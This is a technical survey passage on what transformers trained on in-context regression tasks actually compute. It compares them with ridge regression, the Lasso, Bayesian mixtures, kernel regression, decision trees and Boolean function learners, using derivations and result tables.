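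*Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) extends the question to Mamba, a recurrent architecture that reads the examples one by one and carries forward a summary of them, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier example. It reports that a single Mamba layer trained on random linear tasks performs online gradient descent, which updates the estimate of $w$ once after each example.

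Online gradient descent differs from both neighbour rules and least squares. In the standard 20-dimensional set-up, one pass through 40 examples with the best fixed step size reduces its expected error to about 0.16. That error is well below the 0.7 of three-neighbour averaging, but more than 250 times that of Garg and colleagues' twelve-layer transformer.

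## Do they become ridge regression when the labels are noisy?

Transformers trained on prompts with noisy labels do predict like ridge regression, with the best penalty for that amount of noise. Those trained without noise predict like least squares, even where least squares does badly.

### Why ridge regression is optimal

Suppose each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and each output is $y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $w$ given the examples is

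$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ leaves, apart from a constant,

$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2$$

Ridge regression minimises this quantity, with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the ridge estimate is the most probable $w$. It is also the mean $w$, because the density is Gaussian and a Gaussian peaks at its mean. Predicting the mean always gives the lowest expected squared error, and the noise at the query averages zero, so the best prediction is $\hat w^\top x_q$.

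As the noise vanishes, $\lambda$ tends to zero and the prediction approaches that of minimum-norm least squares. Akyürek and colleagues therefore treat their noiseless result as the limiting case of the noisy one. The derivation doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so ridge regression stays optimal for skewed or correlated inputs as long as the weights and the noise are Gaussian.

### The best-fitting penalty

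Akyürek and colleagues tested this in 8 dimensions. They added noise to the training prompts, varied both $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, and compared the transformer's predictions with those of ridge regression at several penalties. They averaged the squared differences over prompts with fewer than 8 examples, where the choice of penalty matters even with little noise.

The ridge penalty that best fits the transformer's predictions rises with the noise. For every combination of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, this penalty is $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the candidate with the lowest expected error. The test compares a list of penalties, so it determines the transformer's effective penalty only to within the list's spacing.

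### A model that never saw noise

Garg and colleagues instead trained their standard 20-dimensional model without noise, then added noise of variance 1 to the example outputs in the test prompts. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ is the best method for these prompts, but the model closely follows least squares except near 20 examples. As with least squares, its error falls, rises to a peak near 20 examples, and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

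The peak comes from the way least squares handles noise. Its estimate is $\hat w = X^{+}Xw + X^{+}\varepsilon$, where the first term is the noiseless estimate and the second is the error that the noise adds. For Gaussian inputs, the expected squared length of the second term is $\sigma^2 k/(d-k-1)$ when $k \le d-2$ and $\sigma^2 d/(k-d-1)$ when $k \ge d+2$. With $\tau^2 = 1$, the expected normalised error, measured against the noiseless answer, is therefore

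$$1 - \frac{k}{d} + \frac{\sigma^2}{d}\cdot\frac{k}{d-k-1} \quad (k \le d-2), \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{k-d-1} \quad (k \ge d+2)$$

This is Belkin and colleagues' formula with the noise term restored. The expected error is infinite at $k = d-1$, $d$ and $d+1$, although the error on any single prompt is almost always finite.

With about as many examples as dimensions, there is usually some direction in which the example inputs barely vary. If $s$ is the singular value of $X$ that measures their spread in that direction, least squares multiplies the noise there by $1/s$, which is very large when $s$ is small. Ridge regression multiplies it by $s/(s^2+\lambda)$, which never exceeds $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$, or one half when $\lambda = 1$.

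The table gives the expected errors for $d = 20$ and $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$. The ridge figures are numerical approximations.

| Examples $k$ | Least squares | Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.048 |

At 10 or 40 examples, the two methods differ so little that a transformer doing ridge regression would also seem to follow least squares. The peak is the evidence that the model applies little or no penalty. Garg and colleagues say that a model trained on noiseless data can't be expected to learn the penalty.

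Together, the two experiments suggest that the penalty comes from the training data and not the architecture, but the models also differ in depth and problem dimension. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Transformers as Statisticians* by training the same architecture separately on two noise levels. Each model was close to optimal at its own noise level and worse at the other.

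### Choosing a penalty within one prompt

A model trained at a single noise level can use one fixed penalty. To find out whether a transformer can adapt the penalty to the prompt, Bai and colleagues mixed prompts whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 with prompts where it was 0.5. Nothing in the prompt states the noise level. The problems have 20 dimensions and weights of variance $1/20$, so the best penalties are $\lambda = 20\sigma^2$, which is 0.2 for the low noise and 5 for the high noise. (They quote 0.005 and 0.125, because they divide the squared error by the number of examples, here 40.)

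No fixed penalty works well for both kinds of prompt. The next table gives approximate expected losses after 20 examples, calculated from the same theory as the ridge column above. The losses are squared errors against the noisy output, so they include the noise in the query's output.

| Penalty | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.15 | 0.81 |
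| $\lambda = 5$ | 0.26 | 0.65 |

A single GPT-2-style transformer trained on the mixture comes close to the best loss in both columns. Bai and colleagues report that it outperforms ridge regression with any fixed penalty. It nearly matches the correct ridge regression at every prompt length up to 40. They found the same with a 12-layer model that uses a different form of attention, which they trained on four noise levels (0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) with 20 examples per prompt and evaluated on 6,400 test prompts.

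The Bayes-optimal predictor for such a mixture is a weighted average of ridge predictions, one for each noise level $\sigma_j$:

$$\hat y = \sum_j P(\sigma_j \mid X, y)\; \hat w_j^\top x_q, \qquad \hat w_j = (X^\top X + d\sigma_j^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The weight $P(\sigma_j \mid X, y)$ is proportional to the prior probability of noise level $\sigma_j$ times the probability density of the observed outputs given that noise level. Computing this density requires a determinant that depends on the example inputs, which would be awkward for a transformer to approximate.

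Bai and colleagues therefore prove that a transformer can get close to the optimum with a simpler method. Their hand-built network splits the examples into a fitting set and a validation set. Groups of attention heads work in parallel, each running gradient descent on the fitting set to approximate the ridge solution for one penalty. Three more layers measure each solution's error on the validation set and average the solutions whose error is close to the lowest. For $K$ noise levels and $N$ examples, the network's expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$.

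The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Its bound is also too loose to explain the experiment, since $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$ is about 0.26 with two noise levels and 40 examples. The trained model probably doesn't hold examples back in this way. With 20 examples and the lower noise, reserving five for validation would raise the expected loss from about 0.12 to about 0.29, whereas the trained model comes close to the optimum at that length.

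### Mixtures of function classes

The same reasoning applies when the hidden function, not just the noise, comes from one of several families. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the families' predictions, weighting each by that family's probability given the examples. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) examines many more of these mixtures than Bai and colleagues do and reports that high-capacity transformers can learn them in context.

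The study's most direct test draws the weights from a mixture of Gaussians, with the exact Bayesian predictor as a baseline. This predictor combines ridge estimates, one for each Gaussian, that shrink towards that Gaussian's centre instead of zero. The transformers often come close to the Bayesian predictor, but the study also documents departures from it.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) measures the remaining gap on mixtures whose Bayesian predictor has a closed form. The gap generally shrinks with more training prompts and with longer prompts. For a model trained on 12.8 million prompts of length 15, the regression coefficients implied by its outputs follow those of the Bayesian mixture.

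### Weights, inputs and noise that are not Gaussian

When the weights or the noise aren't Gaussian, ridge regression is generally no longer optimal, and a transformer could beat it. *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) changes one part of the problem at a time. It uses the same 12-layer architecture as Garg and colleagues, trained for 500,000 steps in the main experiments. It compares the transformer with least squares, ridge regression, and two solvers for the linear fit with the smallest total absolute error.

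| Part changed | Distribution | Transformer compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exponential, rate 1 | Better up to about 30 examples |
| Weights | Laplace, scale 1 | Better up to about 25 examples |
| Weights | Uniform on the unit sphere | Equal |
| Inputs | Gamma, shape 2 | Equal |
| Inputs | Correlated between successive examples (0.4) | Equal |
| Noise | Bernoulli, probability 0.25 | Slightly better |
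| Noise | Exponential, rate 1 | Better once examples outnumber dimensions |
| Noise | Gamma, shape 2, scale 1 | Better at all lengths |
| Noise | Poisson, rate 1 | Modestly better from about 10 examples |
| Noise | Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | Clearly better |

The results for weights and inputs match Bayesian theory. Changing the inputs leaves ridge regression optimal. Weights on the sphere are still spread evenly over all directions, so minimum-norm least squares remains optimal without noise. Exponential weights are different because they average 1 instead of 0. On short noiseless prompts, an estimator that shrinks towards 1 has half the expected error of one that shrinks towards 0, even if it ignores that the weights are positive.

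Cao and colleagues interpret the transformer's advantage on exponential weights as a sign that it infers the weight distribution from the prompt. A simpler explanation is that it learned the distribution in training, since a model trained on one distribution does not have to identify it again in each prompt. Bai and colleagues' mixed-noise experiment is better evidence of inference from the prompt, because the noise level varies between prompts.

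Most of the noise results are hard to interpret because Bernoulli, exponential, gamma and Poisson noise all have a positive mean, the baselines have no intercept, and Cao and colleagues don't mention centring the noise. Gamma noise of shape 2 and scale 1 has a mean of 2, so least squares on zero-mean inputs misses the noisy output by about 2 on average, however long the prompt is. A transformer can learn to add this constant. The transformer's advantage also grows when they raise the shape of the gamma noise or the rate of the Poisson noise, both of which raise the mean.

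They call the absolute-error fit the maximum-likelihood estimator for exponential noise, but such noise is never negative, so the true estimator also requires every residual to be non-negative. This means they did not compare the transformer with the best classical method. They also describe the training inconsistently, giving the loss for the noise experiments as absolute error in one passage and squared error in another.

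Student-t noise is symmetric around zero, so the missing intercept can't explain that result. With 2 degrees of freedom the noise has infinite variance, and the transformer improves with more examples while least squares and ridge regression don't. With 3 degrees of freedom the variance is finite and the transformer's advantage disappears. Even here the baselines are doubtful, because only one of the two absolute-error solvers improves with more examples, although both are meant to minimise the same quantity.

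### Bayesian inference or a well-tuned penalty?

At a fixed noise level, ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the same predictions as Bayesian averaging, so comparing predictions on such prompts cannot show whether the network represents probabilities. Training on squared error also pushes any sufficiently flexible model towards the Bayesian average, whatever computation the model uses. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) therefore uses the Bayesian predictor as a reference to test against, not as an assumption about the network.

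The double-descent result doesn't settle the question either, because a Bayesian predictor that assumed almost no noise would also follow least squares and have the same peak. Mixed noise levels rule out a single tuned penalty, but a model could still use shortcuts, such as estimating the noise from the residuals and setting the penalty to match.

Prompts with noise levels outside the training mixture could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a model is trained only on noise of 0.1 and 0.5, then tested on noise of 1. The exact Bayesian predictor for the training mixture would settle on a penalty of 5, the correct value for noise of 0.5, because it assigns zero probability to higher noise levels. A procedure that estimated the noise could raise the penalty towards 20, the correct value for the test noise. After 20 examples, the expected error against the noiseless answer would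 be about 0.84 with a penalty of 5 and 0.62 with a penalty of 20, a large enough gap to measure.

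## Do they exploit sparsity as well as the Lasso does?

A transformer trained on sparse linear tasks has about the same average error as the Lasso and much lower error than least squares. But the Lasso isn't the optimal method for these tasks, so a similar error is weaker evidence about the model's computation than it was for least squares or ridge regression.

A linear task is sparse if most of its weights are zero. In Garg and colleagues' version, 3 of the 20 weights are drawn from a Gaussian, the other 17 are zero, and the outputs have no noise. The positions of the three nonzero weights vary randomly between prompts, so the model has to work out which input coordinates matter as well as their weights.

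### How the Lasso finds a sparse fit

The Lasso chooses the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2k}\|y - Xw\|^2 + \alpha\sum_j |w_j|$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. The ridge penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks and the weight hardly ever becomes exactly zero. The Lasso's pull is equally strong at every size, so it can bring small weights all the way to zero.

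There is no general formula for the solution. The standard solver, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), takes a gradient step on the squared error and then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount:

$$w_{t+1} = S_{\eta\alpha}\Big(w_t + \frac{\eta}{k}X^\top(y - Xw_t)\Big), \qquad S_\theta(v)_j = \operatorname{sign}(v_j)\max(|v_j| - \theta,\, 0)$$

The step size $\eta$ is usually one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/k$.

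Suppose the true weights are $(2, 0, 0)$ and the prompt has two examples, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, both with output 2. Every weight vector of the form $(2-c,\, c,\, c)$ fits them. Minimum-norm least squares gives $(1.33, 0.67, 0.67)$, which spreads the weight over all three coordinates.

For $\alpha = 0.6$ the step size is $2/3$ and the shrinkage is 0.4. The first gradient step from zero happens to reach the least-squares weights, and shrinking them gives $(0.93, 0.27, 0.27)$. The second iteration gives $(1.07, 0.13, 0.13)$ and the third gives $(1.2, 0, 0)$. Further iterations change only the first weight, which approaches 1.4.

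For the query $(0,1,1)$ the true answer is 0. The Lasso predicts 0 and least squares predicts 1.33. For the query $(1,0,0)$ the true answer is 2, but the Lasso predicts only 1.4, because the penalty also shrinks the weight that should be nonzero. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this bias, but the solver takes longer to set the other two weights to zero.

### The trained model's errors

Garg and colleagues trained their standard architecture on sparse tasks and compared its errors with the Lasso's. The errors are normalised, and the least-squares column uses the expected error $1 - k/d$, which also holds for sparse weights.

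| Examples | Least squares | Lasso | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The result at 10 examples rules out more than least squares. Consider any method that predicts a weighted sum of the example outputs, $\sum_i \omega_i y_i$, with weights $\omega_i$ that depend only on the inputs. This family includes neighbour rules, kernel smoothers, the averaging estimator, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and gradient descent with a fixed number of steps. The method's error at the query is $(x_q - X^\top\omega)^\top w$. Since the non-zero weights are equally likely to be anywhere and have mean zero, the expected square of this error is

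$$\frac{3}{20}\,\|x_q - X^\top\omega\|^2$$

The best choice of $\omega$ makes $X^\top\omega$ the projection of the query onto the span of the example inputs, as least squares does. So no method in the family can have an expected error below 0.5 at 10 examples, but the transformer's is 0.09.

The weights the transformer gives the examples must therefore depend on the outputs. The Lasso's weights do too, since the outputs determine which coordinates it keeps. A kernel smoother could avoid the limit only if its similarity measure also depended on the outputs.

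### How much a match with the Lasso proves

The Lasso's error depends on its penalty $\alpha$. Garg and colleagues tried five values, from 1 down to 0.0001 in factors of ten, and kept 0.01 because it had the lowest error at 10 examples. They did not tune $\alpha$ for 5 examples, so the transformer's small advantage there may only reflect a poorly chosen penalty.

A similar experiment by Bai and colleagues had a less favourable result. They trained a 12-layer transformer with a different form of attention, again with 3 non-zero weights out of 20 and 10 noiseless examples. It outperformed least squares but matched the Lasso only for some values of the Lasso's penalty. Of the five kinds of task they tried, this was the only one where the transformer didn't match the best baseline.

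Even a well-tuned Lasso is not Bayes-optimal here. Its solution is the most probable weight vector if the noise is Gaussian and the weights follow a Laplace distribution. That distribution peaks sharply at zero but gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, whereas 17 of the 20 weights are exactly zero. The most probable vector also generally differs from the posterior mean, although the two are equal under the Gaussian prior behind ridge regression.

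The best possible error follows from a short calculation, which is not one of Garg and colleagues' results. There are

$$\binom{20}{3} = 1140$$

possible sets of three coordinates. A method could go through them all, fit three weights to the examples for each set, and keep any set that fits exactly. The true set always fits. With three examples every other set fits as well, because three equations in three unknowns have a solution.

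With four examples, a wrong set gives four equations in only three weights, so the output vectors it can produce form a three-dimensional subspace of four-dimensional space. The true outputs also depend on at least one coordinate outside the wrong set. That coordinate's values in the four examples are random and independent of the subspace, so the true output vector lies in the subspace with probability zero. The probability that any of the 1,139 wrong sets fits is therefore also zero. The search recovers the function almost surely, and the Bayes-optimal error is zero with four or more examples.

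By this standard, an error of 0.58 after 5 examples is very poor, and the Lasso's 0.62 is no better. The comparison is a little unfair with so few examples because the search relies on exact arithmetic. By a rough estimate, if the non-zero weights are close to 1, the best-fitting wrong set misses the output vector by only about 0.002 with four examples and 0.06 with five. A typical output is about 1.7, so a network that computes with errors of a few per cent could not reliably pick the right set. With ten examples the distance is about 1, so limited precision no longer explains an error of 0.09. The amount of computation is a more likely obstacle, since the search solves over a thousand small regression problems for each prompt.

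Similar errors guaranteed similar predictions when the baseline was least squares, but they don't here because the Lasso isn't Bayes-optimal. In units where a typical true answer has size 1, errors of 0.09 and 0.08 mean typical misses of 0.30 and 0.28. The typical gap between the transformer's prediction and the Lasso's could be anywhere from 0.02, if they miss in the same direction, to 0.58, if they miss in opposite directions.

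### Building the Lasso out of layers

Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer can compute the Lasso approximately. Each layer of their hand-built network carries out one iteration of the solver on an estimate of $w$ stored in the tokens. Two attention heads perform the gradient step. The feed-forward network does the shrinking, which requires only two hidden units per weight:

$$S_\theta(v) = \max(v - \theta,\, 0) - \max(-v - \theta,\, 0)$$

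Let $\beta$ be an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/k$, and let $B$ be at least twice the length of the Lasso's weight vector. The number of layers

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{\beta B^2}{\epsilon} \right\rceil + 1$$

is then enough to bring the Lasso objective to within $\epsilon$ of its minimum. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the depth. Their construction for ridge regression is much cheaper, because its depth grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

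With 10 examples in Garg and colleagues' set-up, $\beta$ is about 6 and $B$ about 3.5, so the theorem needs roughly 700 layers to guarantee $\epsilon = 0.1$. With twelve layers, its bound on the error is more than 6, while the objective starts at only about 1.5 when all weights are zero. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a twelve-layer model reaches the Lasso's error.

The guarantee also applies to the objective's value, not to the weights or the predictions. In the worked example with $\alpha = 0.01$, the objective is 0.027 at the least-squares weights and 0.020 at the Lasso's. These values differ by only 0.007, but the two predictions for the query $(0,1,1)$ differ by 1.33.

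Bai and colleagues also prove a result directly about prediction error. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the number of examples $k$ is at least of order $s \log d$, where $s$ is the number of non-zero weights, a transformer can predict with an excess error of order $\sigma^2 s \log d / k$. The excess error of least squares with many examples is of order $\sigma^2 d/k$, so the transformer's advantage is large when $s$ is much smaller than $d$. The same network works for every $s$ that meets the condition. But its depth grows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so the result doesn't cover the noiseless tasks in either group's sparse-regression experiments.

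### Faster solvers learned in training

A transformer need not use the standard solver's step sizes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that training finds a solver suited to the tasks. They start from LISTA, an older method that treats a fixed number of ISTA iterations as network layers and learns the matrices and the amount of shrinkage from data. LISTA and its standard variants assume that the input matrix $X$ is the same for every problem, but here each prompt has a new one.

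Liu and colleagues construct a transformer whose layers avoid this restriction:

$$w_{t+1} = S_{\theta_t}\Big(w_t + \frac{1}{2k+1}M_t X^\top(y - Xw_t)\Big)$$

The matrix $M_t$ and the threshold $\theta_t$ are fixed after training, while $X$ and $y$ come from the prompt. $M_t$ rescales the gradient to suit the usual spread of the inputs. For noiseless prompts that are long enough, they prove that the error in the weights themselves falls by at least a constant factor with each layer, which is much faster than the $1/L$ rate in Bai and colleagues' construction.

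"Long enough" is demanding, though. The required number of examples is

$$\frac{8(4s-2)^2(\log d + \log s - \log\delta)}{c}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $c$ is an unspecified constant. For $s = 3$, $d = 20$ and $\delta = 0.1$ this is about $5100/c$, so unless $c$ is very large the theorem doesn't apply to prompts of 10 examples.

They also trained two 12-layer transformers on such prompts, one with the dimensions of their construction and one like Garg and colleagues' model. The second had the lowest prediction error, followed by the first and then the constructed algorithm with trained parameters. All three outperformed ISTA and an accelerated version of it, each stopped after 12 iterations. This suggests that a trained layer achieves more than one ordinary ISTA iteration. It isn't evidence that transformers outperform the Lasso, because neither version of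 ISTA had finished computing the Lasso solution.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues restricted the non-zero weights to the first 10 coordinates in both training and testing. Both transformers improved considerably. The constructed algorithm improved about as much only when the experimenters built in this restriction by setting the other input columns to zero. This cut its error almost tenfold, to about 0.07.

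This gain is better evidence that the transformers learned in training which 10 weights could be non-zero than that they make better use of sparsity. Least squares restricted to those 10 coordinates is exact after 10 noiseless examples, because the examples give 10 equations in 10 unknowns.

### What the heads of a trained model do

In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) looked inside trained models. Their tasks had 16 dimensions, 4 non-zero weights and noisy outputs. On short prompts, the transformers outperformed least squares and ridge regression, and models with more heads had lower error.

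They measured how much each head matters by setting its output to zero and recording the increase in error. No head stood out in the first layer, but in each later layer one head mattered more than the rest. They then removed all but the most important head from every later layer and trained the pruned model further on the same data. Linear readouts from each layer predicted almost as well as they had before pruning.

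Chen and colleagues infer a two-stage procedure. The first layer estimates how strongly each input coordinate correlates with the output,

$$\hat r_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i x_{ij}\,y_i$$

and multiplies that coordinate by $\hat r_j$ in every example and in the query. The later layers run gradient descent on the rescaled inputs. These $\hat r_j$ are the weights of the averaging estimator, which serve here as a rough guide to the coordinates that matter. Rescaling multiplies the gradient step for the original weight $w_j$ by $\hat r_j^2$, so weights on weakly correlated coordinates grow slowly.

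In the worked example $\hat r = (2, 1, 1)$, so the first weight moves four times as fast for the same gradient. Gradient descent then converges to $(1.78, 0.22, 0.22)$, which is closer to the true $(2, 0, 0)$ than the least-squares solution is. None of the weights is exactly zero, because gradient descent lacks the Lasso's shrinking step.

The evidence for the first stage is indirect. Chen and colleagues took the first layer's representations of several queries, ran gradient descent on them with their true outputs, and measured the error on one further query. Representations from models with four or eight heads gave lower errors than those from a single-head model. Several heads therefore produce more useful representations, but this doesn't show that they compute $\hat r_j$. Applying the proposed rescaling directly to the examples also improved gradient descent, though the network may not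 use this procedure.

The procedure would also struggle on prompts as short as Garg and colleagues'. With 10 examples and a weight vector of typical length, $\hat r_j$ for an irrelevant coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.55, while a typical non-zero weight is about 1, so some of the 17 irrelevant coordinates will often look more important than a relevant one. Chen and colleagues' error bounds are comparable to the Lasso's, apart from logarithmic factors, when the examples outnumber the dimensions, but worse when they don't. Garg and colleagues' model matches the Lasso with half as many examples as dimensions, so it probably does more than this procedure, such as updating the choice of coordinates in later layers.

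Liu and colleagues' construction would do that, since it shrinks the weights in the feed-forward network of every layer. Chen and colleagues leave feed-forward networks out of their theory and acknowledge that the role of these networks remains unclear. Disabling the feed-forward networks one layer at a time would be a way to compare the two accounts.

### Coefficients and unfamiliar sparsity

None of these experiments compares a trained model's implied weights with the Lasso's. Garg et al. and Bai et al. compare prediction errors. Liu et al. prove a result about weights but judge their trained transformers by prediction error. Chen et al. compare their procedure with the Lasso only in theory.

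Applying Garg and colleagues' gradient test to a sparse task would be an easy way to check whether the model gives zero weight to the same coordinates as the Lasso and shrinks the other weights by a similar amount. A model that averaged over several plausible sets of coordinates would instead have many small non-zero weights.

All four groups' main experiments also test models at the sparsity used in training, so they don't show whether a model trained on three non-zero weights can handle five, or twenty. The Lasso can, because its objective doesn't contain the number of non-zero weights, although the best penalty may change. With all 20 weights non-zero and 40 noiseless examples, the Lasso with $\alpha = 0.01$ has an expected normalised error of about 0.001, by approximate calculation. A model that always used exactly three coordinates would have an error of about one half on the same prompts,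 even if it picked the three largest weights and estimated them perfectly.

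## What do they learn when the function is not linear?

On most nonlinear tasks, trained transformers predict much better than a neighbour rule, but on some tasks they do no better than chance. They also learn a neighbour rule when the training task calls for one. These comparisons are harder to interpret than those for linear functions because the standard methods are often far from optimal.

### Decision trees

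A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to an end point, called a leaf, which holds the output. Garg and colleagues' trees have four levels of tests and 16 leaves. Each test checks the sign of one of the input's 20 coordinates, chosen at random, and the leaf values are Gaussian with variance 1.

They trained their standard architecture on prompts from such trees and compared it with two common methods. Greedy tree learning builds a tree from the top down, always picking the split that most reduces the variance of the outputs. XGBoost adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives normalised errors after 100 examples.

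| Method | Full inputs | Signs only |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |

The last column shows how much prior knowledge matters. Every training tree splits at zero, so the transformer could learn this from millions of trees, whereas the baselines had to find the thresholds from 100 examples. Giving the baselines only the signs of the inputs halves XGBoost's error. The transformer could also learn that every tree has four levels and that the outputs contain no noise. Without noise, two examples with exactly the same output almost certainly come from the same leaf, but neither baseline uses this information.

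Greedy learning also suits these trees poorly. Because the leaf values are independent, the top split explains less than 3% of the output variance in half of all trees. With 100 examples, some coordinate that the tree never tests explains about as much by chance, so the greedy method often splits on the wrong coordinate first.

A neighbour rule with a fixed distance can't explain the transformer's result. As with sparse linear tasks, there is a limit to how well any method can do if it weights the example outputs using only the inputs. Here, an approximate calculation puts the lowest error such a method can reach at about 0.63. The transformer must therefore use the outputs to decide which examples are relevant. A fitted decision tree does this too, then averages the outputs in the query's leaf. That average is also a neighbour average, but its neighbourhoods depend on the prompt, so the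 tree result does not rule out this more flexible kind of lookup.

### Two-layer networks

Garg and colleagues' other nonlinear class consists of random neural networks with 100 hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \alpha_i \max(w_i^\top x,\, 0)$$

The entries of each $w_i$ have variance 1 and each $\alpha_i$ has variance $2/100$. The baseline is a network of the same shape, trained on the examples in the prompt for 5,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. After 100 examples, the baseline and the transformer both have an error of 0.17.

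It would be tempting to conclude that the transformer trains a small network internally, but a much simpler method has about the same error. Since $f$ is a sum of 100 independent random terms, its values at any few inputs are close to jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process, and its covariance function $K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')]$ describes it completely if its mean is zero. Here

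$$K(x, x') = \frac{\|x\|\|x'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\phi + (\pi - \phi)\cos\phi\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two inputs. The Bayes-optimal predictor for a Gaussian process is kernel ridge regression:

$$\hat y = \sum_i c_i K(x_i, x_q), \qquad (\mathbf{K} + \lambda I)\,c = y$$

The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of examples, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance, which is zero for these tasks. Ordinary ridge regression is the special case in which $K$ is an inner product.

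This method has an approximately calculated error of about 0.16 after 100 examples. The transformer and the trained network are therefore both close to the lowest possible error, so their tie is little evidence of how either makes its predictions. The transformer captures some curvature, since a linear fit with an intercept and the best penalty has a higher error of about 0.22.

Garg and colleagues also tested the same transformer on linear functions, which it had not seen in training. The values in the last column of the table are again approximate calculations.

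| Examples | Transformer | Trained network | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The transformer learns linear functions more slowly than least squares, but about as fast as an optimal predictor for random networks would. That predictor continues to allow for curvature even though the functions are linear.

### Boolean functions

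A Boolean function maps a string of bits to 0 or 1. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from scratch on several classes of these functions. For many of these classes, learning theorists know whether an efficient algorithm can learn them and how many examples it needs.

A conjunction outputs 1 only if certain bits have certain values. A 3-term DNF outputs 1 if at least one of three conjunctions does. An integer halfspace outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the bits, with integer weights, passes a threshold. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its relevant bits are 1. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for the last input in the prompt.

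| Class | Bits | Points | Nearest neighbour | Trained network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| 3-term DNF | 28 | 100 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Integer halfspaces | 20 | 70 | 70.0 | 90.6 | 86.4 |
| Parity, 2 relevant bits | 10 | 140 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity, any subset | 20 | 140 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour labels | 10 | 100 | 100.0 | not applicable | 100.0 |

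In the first three rows, the transformer clearly beats the nearest-neighbour rule. But on halfspaces it does worse than a feed-forward network trained on the examples in the prompt.

The models clearly fail to learn parities, even though the prompts contain enough information to identify them. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits well within 140 examples. A likely obstacle is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess with one wrong bit therefore does no better than chance, which gives gradient training little signal for improving a partly correct guess.

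The transformer did not use a nearest-neighbour rule either, although it could have learned one and doing so would have lowered its training loss on parities. With 10 bits, two of them relevant, the nearest example usually differs from the query in a single bit, and that bit is irrelevant four times out of five. Copying the nearest example's label is right 82% of the time. Attention can easily encode this rule, and the last row shows that the same kind of model can learn to copy the nearest label perfectly when the training labels follow the rule. In each of those prompts, the first 20 labels are random and the other 80 come from the nearest earlier input.

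Attention matters for the nearest-neighbour task. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, matches the transformer on conjunctions but reaches only 79.1% on nearest-neighbour labels. Hyena, which uses long convolutions instead of attention, reaches 85.5%.

### Switching to a faster method

Some sets of examples are much more informative than random ones. A teaching sequence is a list of examples that only one function in the class fits. For the conjunction "bit 2 is 1, bit 6 is 0 and bit 7 is 1", five examples are enough. Two have output 1 and differ in every bit except these three, which rules out any condition on the other bits. The other three have output 0 and each breaks a different one of the conditions, which proves that the condition is needed. A conjunction with $m$ conditions has a teaching sequence of length $m + 2$.

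Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on prompts that begin with the shortest teaching sequence and continue with random examples. As soon as the sequence ended, the models predicted almost perfectly for conjunctions, 3-term DNFs and even for parities with few relevant bits. Feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent on the same teaching sequences needed more examples, so the transformers weren't reproducing that kind of training.

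A model's performance depended on the prompts it was trained on. A model trained only on random examples of conjunctions gained little from a teaching sequence at test time, and one trained only on teaching sequences did badly without them. A third model, trained on an equal mixture, was close to optimal on both kinds of prompt.

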